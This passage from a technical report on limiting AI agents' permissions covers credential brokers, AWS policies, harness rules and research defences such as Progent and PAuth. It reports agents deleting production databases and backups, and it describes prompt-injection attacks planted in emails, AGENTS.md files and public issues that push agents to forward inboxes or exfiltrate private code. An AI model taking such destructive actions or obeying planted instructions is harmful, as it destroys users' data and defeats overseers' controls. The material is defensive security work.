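Expiry offers no protection while a credential is valid, and a fifteen-minute credential leaves ample time for an action that takes nine seconds. Expiry also achieves little if the agent can request a new credential whenever the old one stops working. The issuing service therefore needs a rule about who may request which credentials. Under strict separation, it refuses every request for production access from the development environment.

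### A broker that attaches the credential

A credential broker is a program that holds credentials for an agent. The agent sends it a request without a credential. The broker checks the request against its rules, attaches the credential and passes the request to the service. The agent sees only the reply, so it cannot copy the credential, leak it or use it for another purpose.

If PocketOS had kept the domain token in a broker that forwarded only domain changes, the agent would have found no token in the file, and the broker would have blocked a deletion request. The broker needs these rules. If it forwards every request, the token stays secret but the agent can still do everything the token allows, which brings back the confused deputy problem that Hardy described.

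An MCP server can act as a broker. Railway runs one, and Abdelwahab says its users log in through a browser and choose which projects to share. The connection then uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on disk. Crane objects that Railway built this server on the same authorisation model as the API. Abdelwahab answers that the server offers only predefined tools, so an agent cannot "go rogue". That holds only if the agent cannot reach the API another way. The PocketOS agent sent its request directly to the API, and any agent that finds a working token can do the same.

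Madden describes a similar plan for databases hosted by Prisma. An agent would ask Prisma's service to run a migration remotely. The agent would hold a token for making such requests but never the administrator's database address. As of July 2026, Prisma had announced this service but not released it.

By the strict definition, such a token is still a production credential, since its holder can cause changes in production. It allows far less than a database password does, so a company might reasonably accept it as an exception, but the company should still count it as part of the agent's authority.

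### Work that seems to need production

Some faults appear only in production, for example because one customer's record has an unusual form. An agent that has only invented test data may never reproduce them.

Replit deals with this by letting the agent read a replica, a continuously updated copy of the production database that accepts no changes. The agent can examine the troublesome record but cannot delete it. However, it can now see customers' data, which may include text that strangers wrote. If the agent can also send information out, it has all three parts of the "lethal trifecta" that Willison warned about. A more cautious team could have a person copy the record into the development database after removing the personal details. That works for a fault in the data, but not for one that appears only under heavy traffic.

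A migration eventually has to change production, but the agent does not have to apply it. In Replit, the agent changes the structure of the development database only. When the user publishes the application, Replit works out the changes that production needs, warns about any that could remove data, and applies them once the user approves. The user can first try the application on a temporary copy of production with the changes in place. Prisma's planned service would also test a migration on a duplicate and take a backup just before running it on the real database.

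An agent with only development credentials can only propose changes to production, but those changes can still destroy data. If an agent renames a column in development, Replit asks the user at publication to confirm that it is a rename. Without that confirmation, Replit drops the column's data, so keeping the data depends on the user reading and understanding the question.

Development and production are harder to keep apart when they share resources. Replit's older system created shared databases by accident. When a user copied an application, the copy kept the original's database address, so both applications and their published versions used the same database. Replit set 8 June 2026 as the date for shutting down the shared databases and warned that applications still using them could permanently lose data.

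Developers also share some resources deliberately. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes how Alexey Grigorev put a new website on the same cloud infrastructure as an established one. Claude had advised against this, but he thought separate setups were not worth the trouble or cost. He used Terraform, a program that creates or destroys servers and databases from a written description. While clearing up duplicated resources, Claude Code ran Terraform's "destroy" operation on a description that covered both sites. This deleted the servers, a database with two and a half years of records, and the snapshots Grigorev had counted on as backups. Amazon support helped restore the data in about a day.

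Both of Grigorev's sites were live, so this was not a mix-up between development and production. But the same thing can happen when a test site and a live site share infrastructure. If a team cannot divide a shared resource, it should treat all of it as production. This is easy to overlook, as with Crane's token. Even if the token could only have changed domains, an agent in staging could have used it to cut customers off from the live service.

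### The costs of separation

A second environment costs money. Replit charges for the computing time and storage of each production database, though the computing charges stop after five minutes without activity. For a small project, the effort of setting everything up twice may be a bigger obstacle than the money. *The Vibe Coder's Guide to Supabase Environments* (prashant, 2025), published almost a year before the Opus 5 incident, tells Supabase's customers that this need not be painful. Such advice helps only those who read it, whereas Replit's current system creates separate development and production databases automatically.

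Test data also diverges from production data over time. Replit warns that some structural changes can fail on existing production records, such as when a new rule requires unique values but the live table contains duplicates. A development database with a few invented rows would not reveal this problem. Copying production data into development would, but it would also let the agent read customers' details. A temporary copy that only the publishing process can reach avoids some of this exposure, but it adds another environment to build and check.

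Repairs will probably also take longer, though it is hard to say by how much. An agent with direct access can correct a faulty record as soon as it finds it. When the environments are separate, the agent has to prepare the change in development, and a person has to review and release it. Replit adds that publishing can briefly take the application offline. During a serious outage this delay may be harmful, and a developer under pressure may be tempted to paste a production password into the agent's workspace. Unless somebody later removes the password and replaces it, the agent's workspace will still have access to production.

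## Setting fixed limits on tools and tokens

An agent that cannot reach production can still damage the systems it can reach. An organisation can restrict it there by setting limits before the agent starts and applying them to every task. These limits cannot closely fit each task, but people can review and test them in advance.

### Four layers of limits

Suppose a company's support agent looks up customers' orders in a database. The company can limit the agent at four layers.

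| Layer | Example of a limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent has an order-lookup tool but cannot run commands | The harness |
| Arguments | The lookup tool accepts one order number, not a free-form query | The tool or its server |
| Credential | The tool's database login can read the orders table and nothing else | The database, for that login |
| Resource | The database is a copy that accepts no changes | The database, for every login |

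Suppose a fault in the harness lets the agent run any command, and the agent connects to the database with the tool's login. The first two limits no longer apply, but if the agent tries to delete an order, the database rejects the request because the login doesn't have permission to delete orders. This check covers every request made with that login and runs on another computer, in a program the agent cannot alter.

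The credential limit fails if the agent finds a more powerful login, as the PocketOS agent found a more powerful token. The resource limit would still hold unless that login could also switch it off, because the copy refuses changes from every login.

The first two layers are still useful, partly because they can set limits that a credential often cannot. A login that can read the orders table can usually read every order, whereas the lookup tool returns one at a time. Choosing which tools an agent gets also takes more care as the number of available tools grows. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that take actions.

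A service's limits hold only if it checks every request. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario in which a customer support agent receives broad access at start-up and relies on that initial approval from then on. An attacker who takes over a scheduling component can then make the agent call sensitive account functions, because nothing checks the individual requests. Microsoft's July 2026 guidance likewise advises each service to check roles and scope on every call and not to trust the program that coordinates the agents.

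### A role, a boundary and a condition

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, has built-in ways to set the credential limit. A program can temporarily take on an identity called a role, and the policies attached to the role list what it may do. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends giving an agent's role no permissions at first and adding only those each task requires. An AWS tool can draft a policy from logs of what the role has used. Someone should still review the draft, because the logs would also include anything the role used but should not have.

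The following illustrative policy lets an agent start and stop development servers in AWS's Irish region:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": ["ec2:StartInstances", "ec2:StopInstances"],
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {
        "aws:ResourceTag/environment": "development",
        "aws:RequestedRegion": "eu-west-1"
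      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The "Action" line permits two operations. The asterisk stands for any server, but the condition limits this to servers in the Irish region tagged "environment: development". AWS denies anything that no policy allows, so the agent cannot delete any server or stop a production server.

A permission boundary is a second policy that sets the most a role can ever do. It grants nothing itself. If R is the set of operation–resource pairs that the role's policies allow and B is the set inside the boundary, the agent can use only the pairs in both:

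E = R ∩ B

Suppose the boundary covers starting, stopping and restarting servers, with the same two conditions. The agent cannot restart a server yet, because R does not include that operation. If a colleague then attaches a policy that allows everything, R contains every pair, but E grows only to equal B.

| Request | With the policy above | After the colleague's change |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a development server | Allowed | Allowed |
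| Restart a development server | Refused | Allowed |
| Delete a development server | Refused | Refused |
| Stop a production server | Refused | Refused |
| Change the role's own policies | Refused | Refused |

The last row shows the main reason to have a boundary. Without one, an agent that can edit policies could raise its own privileges, which is why AWS lists a missing boundary as a common mistake. The result in the row above depends on where the condition is written. If only the role's policy contained the condition, the colleague's change would override it, and the agent could stop production servers.

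The condition also depends on accurate tags. An agent that could change tags could label a production server "development" and then stop it, so the boundary should also exclude permission to change tags. A person who mislabels a production server as "development" would also let the agent stop it.

AWS can also restrict requests by time and source network. These conditions mainly protect against stolen credentials. A credential that works only from the company's network is of little use to an outsider who copies it, but the agent's own mistaken requests come from that network and pass the check.

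An organisation can also cap the permissions of all the accounts its agents use, and a session policy can narrow a role for a single task. Both limits can remove pairs from E but never add any. The next section covers limits that change from task to task.

### Official guidance

The six agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In the same document, they recommend controls for high-stakes actions, including human approval, so they evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks.

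In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation lets an agent install software patches and, for convenience, gives it more access than it needs by letting it write across the file system. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, even though the insider is not in the IT group that should control them.

Two fixed limits would help. First, the organisation could let the agent write only to the places where patches go. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners separately recommend that agents have no write access to logs. Second, as AWS suggests, the organisation could pass the user's identity along with the agent's request, so that the service can apply the user's permissions as well as the agent's. The insider could then not use the agent to delete anything they had no right to delete themselves.

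The agencies also want organisations to forbid agents from changing their own privileges. They suggest dividing work among roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them.

Microsoft gives similar advice in more detail. It recommends building each role around the smallest meaningful unit of work, such as "Create a draft ticket", rather than around a team or department. An agent that both investigates and repairs faults should use separate roles or tools for reading and writing. Microsoft also recommends limiting each role by resource, data sensitivity and operation, and then examining all of an agent's roles together.

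OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, has one for agentic applications. According to the security company Aikido, the 2026 list introduces "least agency", the principle that an agent should have only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This principle covers more than permissions, because an organisation can also reduce an agent's autonomy by requiring approval for an action that its credential allows.

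None of these recommendations includes a method for finding the minimum access for an agent whose steps an organisation cannot predict. The US standards institute NIST asked the public how to establish least privilege when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference session on NIST's next steps scheduled for 10 November.

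The guidance is more useful for ruling out obviously excessive access than for setting exact limits. It is based largely on expert judgement and long experience with ordinary software, so it gives little idea of how much harm each control would prevent.

### Allow, ask and deny rules

Coding harnesses have their own rules for the first two layers. In Claude Code, a settings file can contain three lists:

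```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny":  ["Read(./secrets/**)", "Bash(aws *)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "allow": ["Bash(git *)", "Bash(aws s3 ls)"]
  }
}
```

"Bash" is the tool that runs commands, and an asterisk matches any text. The harness blocks calls that match a deny rule, prompts a person to approve or reject calls that match an ask rule, and runs calls that match an allow rule.

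Calls often match more than one rule. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, explains that the harness checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and stops at the first match. With the settings above:

- "git status", which lists changed files, matches only an allow rule and runs.
- "git push origin main", which uploads code, matches an ask rule and an allow rule, so the harness asks.
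- "aws s3 ls", which lists stored files, matches a deny rule and an allow rule, so the harness refuses.

The last result may surprise whoever wrote the narrower allow rule. A deny rule applies even when a more specific allow rule matches, so it cannot have exceptions. To let the agent list files, the author would have to remove the broad prohibition on "aws" commands. It is safer to first give the agent an AWS role that can only list files, which makes the prohibition unnecessary.

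If a call matches no rule, the user's chosen mode determines what happens. Manual mode normally prompts the user for approval. "Don't Ask" mode blocks any call that would otherwise require a prompt, so the allow rules work much more like a complete list of what the agent may do.

If a deny rule contains only a tool's name, Claude Code removes that tool from what the model sees. If the rule covers only some uses of the tool, as "Bash(aws *)" does, the model keeps the tool and the harness blocks the matching calls.

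The order of decisions matters because the rules come from several sources. The user writes some, the organisation may impose others, and a project's files may contain rules written by a stranger. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes what can go wrong: an old "always allow" may override a newer prohibition, a script that runs before each tool call may approve something a deny rule forbids, or a downloaded project may contain settings that widen the agent's access.

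Joshi's remedy is to check prohibitions before the current mode, any scripts, the automatic checker and the person's answer. No later step may turn a refusal or a question into permission. A project's own rules may widen access only after the user has declared the folder trusted. Joshi recommends testing every combination of rule, mode and script result to confirm that the strictest refusal always takes precedence.

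Joshi applied a checklist of 30 such requirements to Crewroom, Joshi's own harness. Eleven held, 14 did not and five were not tested. The requirement to decide prohibitions first was among those that failed. One builder's assessment of one product can't establish a failure rate for other harnesses, but it does show that the correct order is much easier to write down than to enforce everywhere.

Claude Code users can install "mods", pieces of code that run inside the harness. According to Soldani, a mod on an individual's unmanaged computer can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. Organisations can prevent this with managed settings, which users' own settings cannot override. But Anthropic describes the managed settings it delivers from its servers as a client-side control and not a security boundary, because a user on an unmanaged computer can get around them without administrator rights.

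### Allowlists and denylists

An allowlist names what a system permits, while a denylist names what it forbids. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for allowlists based on what happens when someone forgets an entry. The two kinds of list also fail differently when someone writes an entry incorrectly.

The effect of an invalid list in Claude Code's managed settings depends on which list it is. One denylist names MCP servers that users may not add. If the whole list is invalid, for example because it has the wrong format, Claude Code shows a warning and ignores it, so the list blocks nothing. If the corresponding allowlist is invalid, Claude Code treats it as empty and admits no server that a user adds. If the allowlist of model providers is invalid, Claude Code refuses every provider and does not start.

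An organisation soon notices a mistyped allowlist, because people cannot work. It may not notice that a mistyped denylist is being ignored until an agent uses something the list should have blocked. Soldani therefore advises writing a limit as an allowlist if it must hold even when somebody mistypes it.

The handbook's first edition contained such a mistake in its sample policy, which gave the value "true" for a setting that requires a list of approved plugin sources. Recent versions of Claude Code interpret this as an empty list and block every source, including Anthropic's own. Earlier versions ignored the setting and blocked nothing. The effect of a malformed allowlist therefore depends on how the software handles errors.

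The same policy contained a second mistake. It set Claude Code to apply only the organisation's allowlist of MCP servers but did not supply one. Without an allowlist, Claude Code loads every server that the denylist does not block.

Denylists can also fail safely if developers design for it. When recent versions of Claude Code cannot read the deny or ask rules in the managed permissions, they do not apply the accompanying allow rules either. However, if Claude Code lacks operating-system permission to read the settings file and the organisation has no other managed policy, sessions start without one. An administrator could cause this by accident by setting the file's permissions too strictly.

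The six agencies warn that an incomplete or outdated allowlist may give agents access beyond their intended privileges. They recommend listing the approved versions of each tool as well as its name. Entries should also identify a tool by something that users cannot choose. In Claude Code, an entry can identify an MCP server by its address, the command that starts it, or its name, but the name is only a label the user picked.

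Limits that are too strict can also block legitimate work. Joshi describes a change to Crewroom that hid credential files from agents and passed a security review. But a later check of ordinary work showed that an agent working in a subfolder could no longer read its project's settings. Joshi now recommends running a fixed set of everyday tasks after every security change. AWS warns operators against adding permissions in response to an access error before investigating whether the agent should have made the request.

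### Rules that match the text of a command

Many harness rules check the text of a command. Suppose a rule forbids any command containing "drop table", the database instruction that deletes a table. A developer asks the agent to reset the test data, and the agent uses "npm run reset" to run the project's own script, which drops the table. The harness allows the command because it doesn't contain the forbidden text, so the rule is bypassed without anyone trying to evade it.

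A database login without permission to delete tables would stop this, because the database receives the same instruction whether the agent types it or a script sends it. A rule that searched for words about deletion would probably also have missed the Prisma accident described earlier.

Even without scripts, a harness may interpret a command differently from the shell, the program that carries it out. Joshi argues that before approving a command automatically, the harness must determine exactly how the shell will interpret every character. When checking for forbidden commands, though, it should interpret the text broadly and catch anything that might be dangerous. Any command that is neither approved nor refused should go to a person. Joshi accepts that this means asking people about more harmless commands. Crewroom also failed this requirement.

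Claude Code makes a similar distinction when a command begins by setting a variable that changes how a program behaves. Deny and ask rules still match the command whichever variable it sets, but allow rules match only for certain variables known to be safe.

Text rules are still worth having because they take little effort, stop many plain mistakes before a request leaves the computer, and can trigger an approval prompt, whereas a credential can only permit or refuse. But a company should not rely on them to prevent an unacceptable loss. Rules about files have the same weakness. In the sample settings, "Read(./secrets/**)" limits the harness's reading tool, but a program the agent starts may be able to open those files itself. Preventing that requires isolation by the operating system, which a later section covers.

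### When tokens are too coarse

Restricting an agent through its credentials works only if the service supports the limit the company wants. GitHub's classic tokens do not have separate permissions for reading and writing code, and Railway's narrower tokens probably could not have limited PocketOS's agent to domain changes.

Suppose a hosting service offers 30 operations and can limit a token to one environment but not to particular operations. If an agent only needs to add and remove web domains, its token will still allow 28 other operations, including deleting the database.

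It could keep the token in a credential broker, described in the previous section, that forwards only the two domain operations. The broker still holds a token for all 30 operations, so it has to run where the agent cannot read its files or change its rules. This also applies to Microsoft's suggestion that separate tools can replace separate roles. Two tools that share one powerful token separate reading from writing only as long as the agent cannot access the token.

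A broker that serves many tools accumulates permissions. AWS's gateway for agents, for example, has a single role, which must include every permission the systems behind it require. AWS advises granting the role only those permissions and setting up the gateway's access to each system separately.

The company could also divide the resources so that a broad token covers less. For example, it could move files the agent needs into a separate project. This would not work well for domains, because a domain has to be attached to the application it serves, and that application probably shares an environment with its database.

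If the service allows it, the company could lock the database so that no token can delete it. This would protect the most valuable resource, but the agent could still perform the other 27 operations it doesn't need.

Finally, the agent could prepare the domain change and leave a person to make it. The agent then needs no token, and because most companies rarely change domains, this is probably the easiest option here. A broker makes more sense for work that agents do every day. If neither is practical, the company should treat the token as permission to delete the database when deciding whether to give it to the agent.

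## Fitting permissions to each task

Fixed limits suit an agent that does one kind of work, such as looking up orders, much better than a general assistant. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) notes that a policy written for one task blocks actions the next task needs, while a policy that permits every task is too broad to stop attacks. For example, if an assistant can always make bank transfers, an instruction planted in an email can trigger one while the assistant is only summarising messages.

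A task-scoped permission applies to a single task and ends with it. For each request, a system works out which operations the task needs to perform on which resources, and grants only those permissions. It may have to revise them as the agent works.

Researchers have tried several ways of working out which permissions a task needs. A language model can read the request and write permission rules for it, or a program can choose from the scopes a service already offers. People can describe each tool's requirements in advance. Another way is to remove permissions one at a time and see whether the task still succeeds.

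### Progent: rules written for each request

Progent is a program that checks every tool call an agent makes against a list of rules before the call runs. A rule names a tool and can set conditions on its arguments, for example by allowing messages to only one recipient. Like Claude Code, Progent applies prohibitions first. It blocks any call that matches no rule and returns the reason to the agent, so the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

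A language model writes these rules for each request and revises them as the agent works. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice, titled "TODOs for the week", says:

1. From the request alone, the model writes one rule, which lets the agent search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes new rules for reading emails, looking up the user's Slack name and posting messages.
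3. The agent finds the Slack name, and the model narrows the posting rule to that one recipient.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

The useful request in step 2 and the malicious one in step 4 both arrived in an email, so Progent cannot tell them apart by their source. It compares the old and new rules instead. Let Allowed(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

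Allowed(P′) ⊆ Allowed(P)

and Progent then applies it automatically. Otherwise P′ would allow at least one new call, and Progent requires approval. A solver, a program that decides whether logical statements hold, makes this comparison, so planted text cannot talk it into a different answer. The set of allowed calls can shrink freely but can grow only with approval, which may come from a person or from a setting that accepts or refuses every expansion.

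Shi, He and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as the agent and also wrote the policies. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it, and the agent completed about as many tasks either way. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed.

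In these runs, Progent automatically accepted every expansion of permissions, to imitate a careless user. The guarantee that permissions cannot grow without approval therefore did not contribute to the 1.0% figure, which mainly reflects how seldom planted text misled the model writing the rules. Much of the benefit came from the first policy, which was written before the agent had read anything and cut attack success to 2.5% on its own. Expansions made up only 6% of updates, and no attack succeeded when a security-conscious person reviewed each one along with the first policy.

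Some choices in the AgentDojo test probably make Progent look more effective than it is. The researchers allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools for every task, which helps the agent finish its work but also lets it read things it does not need. They also left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent cannot prevent harm that stays within the task's permissions. GPT-4o is also now an old model. With the newer Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded only 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

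Rules of this kind work best when a tool's arguments are enough to tell what it will do. The arguments of "send money" include a recipient and an amount, but a browser agent's "click" tool takes only a position on the screen. Christodorescu and colleagues consider it senseless to write policies for clicks. They describe ceLLMate, a system that checks the web requests the clicks produce. Rules for a tool that runs any command are also weak, because they have to match the command's text.

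### MiniScope and manifests: choosing from existing permissions

A system can also choose from the permissions a service already offers. Many services define these as scopes under OAuth, the standard behind most screens where users approve an application's access to their accounts. The Model Context Protocol recommends that agents start with minimal scopes and request more as needed, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026).

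MiniScope, a framework by Zhu and others, finds the smallest set of permissions an agent's plan needs and asks the user to approve it. It first reconstructs a hierarchy of which permission scopes contain others. For instance, a scope for managing a mailbox might contain one for reading it, so a plan that only reads mail should get the smaller scope. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) notes that MiniScope builds these hierarchies automatically, so people don't have to write the policy by hand.

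Sometimes two scopes each allow something the other does not. Suppose an agent must read one file, and the service offers either read access to all files or read and write access to one folder. The first option exposes more data, while the second lets the agent do damage. MiniScope assigns a weight to each permission and finds the combination with the lowest total weight using an integer program, a standard method for choosing among whole items. If reading every file has a weight of 3 and writing to the folder has a weight of 4, MiniScope picks the first option, but it would pick the second if the weights were swapped. Which permissions count as minimal therefore depends partly on somebody's view of which harm is worse. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* observes that MiniScope's paper does not discuss whether the combination with the lowest total weight is unique.

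MiniScope also cannot grant access narrower than the smallest suitable scope a service offers, so it would not help with scopes as coarse as those of GitHub's classic tokens.

Permissions can also be set for each tool server, using a manifest that lists what the server may access. Surapani and colleagues cite Bühler and others, who found that MCP servers often run with broad access to their host computer and proposed written access policies for them. Because a manifest applies to the server rather than the task, a file-editing server would have the same access whether the user wanted to correct a spelling mistake or reorganise a project. A manifest is therefore better as an outer limit than as a replacement for task-scoped permissions.

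### PAuth: authorising one exact operation

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that no scope can be narrow enough for some tasks. If a bank offers a scope for making transfers, a user who wants to send Bob $100 has to grant permission to send any amount to anyone. A scope for transfers of up to $500 would still let a hijacked agent send $499 to a thief. A separate scope for every recipient and amount would create too many to manage. Some amounts are also unknown when the user makes the request.

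Sharma and colleagues' system, PAuth, treats the user's request as authorisation for exactly the operations it implies. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. Chase's server receives the request and uses its own language model to work out that it should expect a call transferring money from this user to Citi, equal to the Citi balance divided by four. They call this formula a slice.

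The agent then asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 in an "envelope", a signed record of the value and how Citi produced it. The agent passes the envelope to Chase and requests a transfer of $100. Chase checks the signature and the arithmetic, then makes the transfer. If the agent had asked for $101, or named a different recipient, Chase would have asked the user. Even if an attacker has taken over the agent completely, it cannot invent a larger balance because it cannot produce Citi's signature.

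PAuth's benchmark combines AgentDojo's tasks with some new shopping tasks. It has 100 legitimate tasks, 44 of which need at least three tool calls, and 634 malicious calls that alter an amount or recipient, use the wrong tool or skip a condition. PAuth authorised all 100 tasks without extra questions and blocked all 634 calls.

A perfect score shows that the mechanism works on clear requests. Sharma and colleagues assume that the user's request is unambiguous and that the user has checked it carefully. They treat ambiguity as a separate problem, which an agent could reduce by restating the task for the user to confirm. The request to follow the instructions in Alice's email would probably be hard for PAuth, because it does not state the operations. PAuth also needs more cooperation from services than Progent does. Each service must be able to sign the values it returns and run a language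 model, although the researchers' software adds these abilities without changing the tools themselves.

### Causal gating: showing only the next tool

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) describes risk-aware causal gating, a method that limits which tools an agent can see at each step. The method relies on people to write a contract for each tool, listing the facts the tool needs, the facts it produces, its risk level and any authorisation it requires.

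A program uses these contracts to search for the best chain of tools between the current state and the goal, and shows the agent only the next part of that chain. For a request to reply to Dana's email about the budget, the chain is to search for the email, read it, draft a reply and send it. The sending tool stays hidden until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient, so an instruction planted in the email cannot make the agent use it before then. If the user only wants a summary, the program never shows the agent the sending tool.

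The program prefers the chain with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. The operator sets λ according to how strongly the program should avoid risky tools. Suppose one chain has three low-risk steps and another has only one step, a high-risk deletion. With λ = 0.25, the chains score 3 and 2, so the program chooses the deletion, which has the lower score. With λ = 2, they score 3 and 9, so it chooses the longer chain.

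Iyer and Suresh Babu first tested the method with a simple program in place of a language model. The program followed every planted instruction if the necessary tool was visible, so attacks always succeeded when all the tools were visible. A filter that chose tools by necessity but ignored risk cut the success rate to 25%. Causal gating with λ = 2 cut it to zero, and the program still completed every task. With seven language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon, the success rate was also 25% with the simpler filter and zero with causal gating. The models used about 17% more tokens (the units of text by which providers usually charge) with causal gating than with the simpler filter, partly because of the extra steps for authorisation.

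The researchers wrote the tasks, the risk labels and the attacks themselves. They placed a dangerous shortcut in 20 of the 80 attack tasks, so the 25% figure doesn't measure how often such shortcuts occur in real work. They call the lack of a test on an independent benchmark the most important gap.

As with the hidden tools on GitHub's server, hiding a tool protects only if the agent has no other way to act. The harness must also refuse calls to hidden tools. Once the sending tool becomes visible, the method does not check what the agent sends. The method also requires knowing the chain of tools beforehand, which is realistic for sending an email but much less so for fixing a test that fails for an unknown reason.

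### Aletheia: removing permissions to see what breaks

Many code repositories contain a file of instructions for coding agents, such as AGENTS.md, which explains how to build and test the project. An attacker who can edit this file may add a harmful instruction. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent needs the permissions that such a file calls for.

In one example, a developer wants to rename a function from calculateTotal to calculate_total. The repository's instructions add that the agent must first upload an archive to an outside computer. A language model translates this instruction into permissions to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the outside computer.

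Aletheia runs the task once in a sandbox with all three permissions and then once more for each permission, with only that one removed. Every run starts from the same files and includes the same instructions, so the agent still reads the demand for an upload. Aletheia calls a permission unnecessary if all of the following hold:

- the full run produces code that passes the project's tests
- the run without the permission also produces code that passes
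- removing the permission really reduced what the agent could do.

The last condition matters because permissions overlap. If the instructions also list permission to read the whole folder, removing permission to read the archive inside it has no effect, so a successful run doesn't show whether the agent needed the archive.

If Aletheia finds any unnecessary permission, it flags the file as suspicious. It flagged all 314 files containing attacks and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. A file that requests n permissions needs n + 1 runs, so files that request more permissions take longer to check.

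All of these results come from that one renaming task and one agent model, GPT-5.5. Renaming a function requires very little access, so almost any extra request will look unnecessary. A harder task would be a better test, because its instructions might include a legitimate download or database connection. For example, an instruction to publish the finished package is unnecessary for renaming a function, though a release would require it. Shi, Chen and colleagues therefore treat a flag as a sign that the file's instructions go beyond what the tested task needs, not as proof of an attack.

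The method also does not find the smallest workable set of permissions. If an agent has two editing tools, the task may succeed if either one is removed but fail if both are. A failed run is inconclusive because the agent may have failed for another reason. Even so, an operator who runs the same task every day could use such tests to find permissions worth withdrawing, and then check that the task still works with all of them gone.

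### Elastic least privilege: a price for extra access

Progent and causal gating decide whether to allow a call or show a tool. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which extra access also has a price that the agent can see and consider when it plans. The proposal is untested, and the figures below come from a short simulation with settings that the researchers chose to illustrate the idea.

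An agent always holds a baseline of permissions for free. Its owner sets an envelope, which is the most the agent can obtain without a change of policy. The organisation sets a ceiling, which forbids certain operations and combinations no matter how much the agent is willing to pay.

In the example, a coding agent works for a user with two public repositories, A and D, and 48 private ones. Its baseline permission is to read the issues in A and D. The envelope covers reading and writing code in all 50 repositories and opening pull requests. The ceiling forbids deleting a repository, changing its administration, and combining all three risky properties in Meta's Rule of Two.

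For each minute that the agent holds an extra permission, it pays from a budget. Permission to read has a weight of 1, to write 3 and to administer 9. A multiplier raises the price as the session approaches a forbidden combination:

multiplier = 1 / (1 − φ)

Here φ is the fraction of the forbidden combination that the session already has. The Rule of Two has three properties, so a session with one of them has a φ of 1/3 and a multiplier of 1.5.

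| Risky properties in the session | φ | Multiplier | Price of reading, per minute | Price of writing, per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| One | 1/3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Two | 2/3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| All three | 1 | None | Refused | Refused |

The multiplier applies to every extra permission the agent holds, including those it obtained earlier. A property stays with the session even after the agent gives up the permission that introduced it.

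Each extra permission expires. In the example, it lasts at most 60 minutes divided by its weight, so the limit is 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. An administrative permission would last under 7 minutes if the ceiling allowed it. The agent can return a permission early so that it stops drawing on the budget. The budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units per minute. If it runs out, the agent loses all its extra permissions at once.

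Suppose the user asks the agent to repair a failing build in repository A. The session already has one risky property, because strangers can write public issues. Reading the code uses 1.5 units per minute. The agent reads for six minutes, finds the fault and asks for permission to write. Writing to a public repository adds a second risky property, so the multiplier becomes 3. A small increase for the earlier request brings the total rate to about 14 units per minute. The agent finishes six minutes later and returns both permissions.

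The repair totals 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. If the agent had asked for both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, the total would have been 12 × 20 = 240 units.

In a second task, the agent summarises the issues in repository D, one of which contains an instruction to collect and publish the user's private code. The agent requests one private repository per minute. The surcharge for repeated requests grows, bringing the total price to 49.3 units per minute by the eighth repository. The agent's budget doesn't cover a ninth. Its owner receives a single question about all the remaining requests. About ten minutes later the budget runs out, and the agent loses access to the eight repositories.

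By then the agent has had access to each repository for between 11 and 18 minutes, long enough to read it. The code does not leak, because opening a public pull request would add the third property, which the ceiling forbids. Parkinson and colleagues themselves say that the ceiling, not the budget, prevented the theft. The budget limited how many repositories the agent could read and drew the owner's attention to odd behaviour.

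Whether an agent would respond to prices is untested. A language model has no reason of its own to save units, and it might ignore the price or leave a task unfinished to save them. The researchers suggest comparing agents that get no signal, an instruction to prefer least privilege, visible prices, or visible prices with an enforced budget. An attacker could also use up the budget to block legitimate work. Neither the price nor the ceiling would apply to a forgotten token in a file, like the one at PocketOS.

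### When the policy itself is wrong

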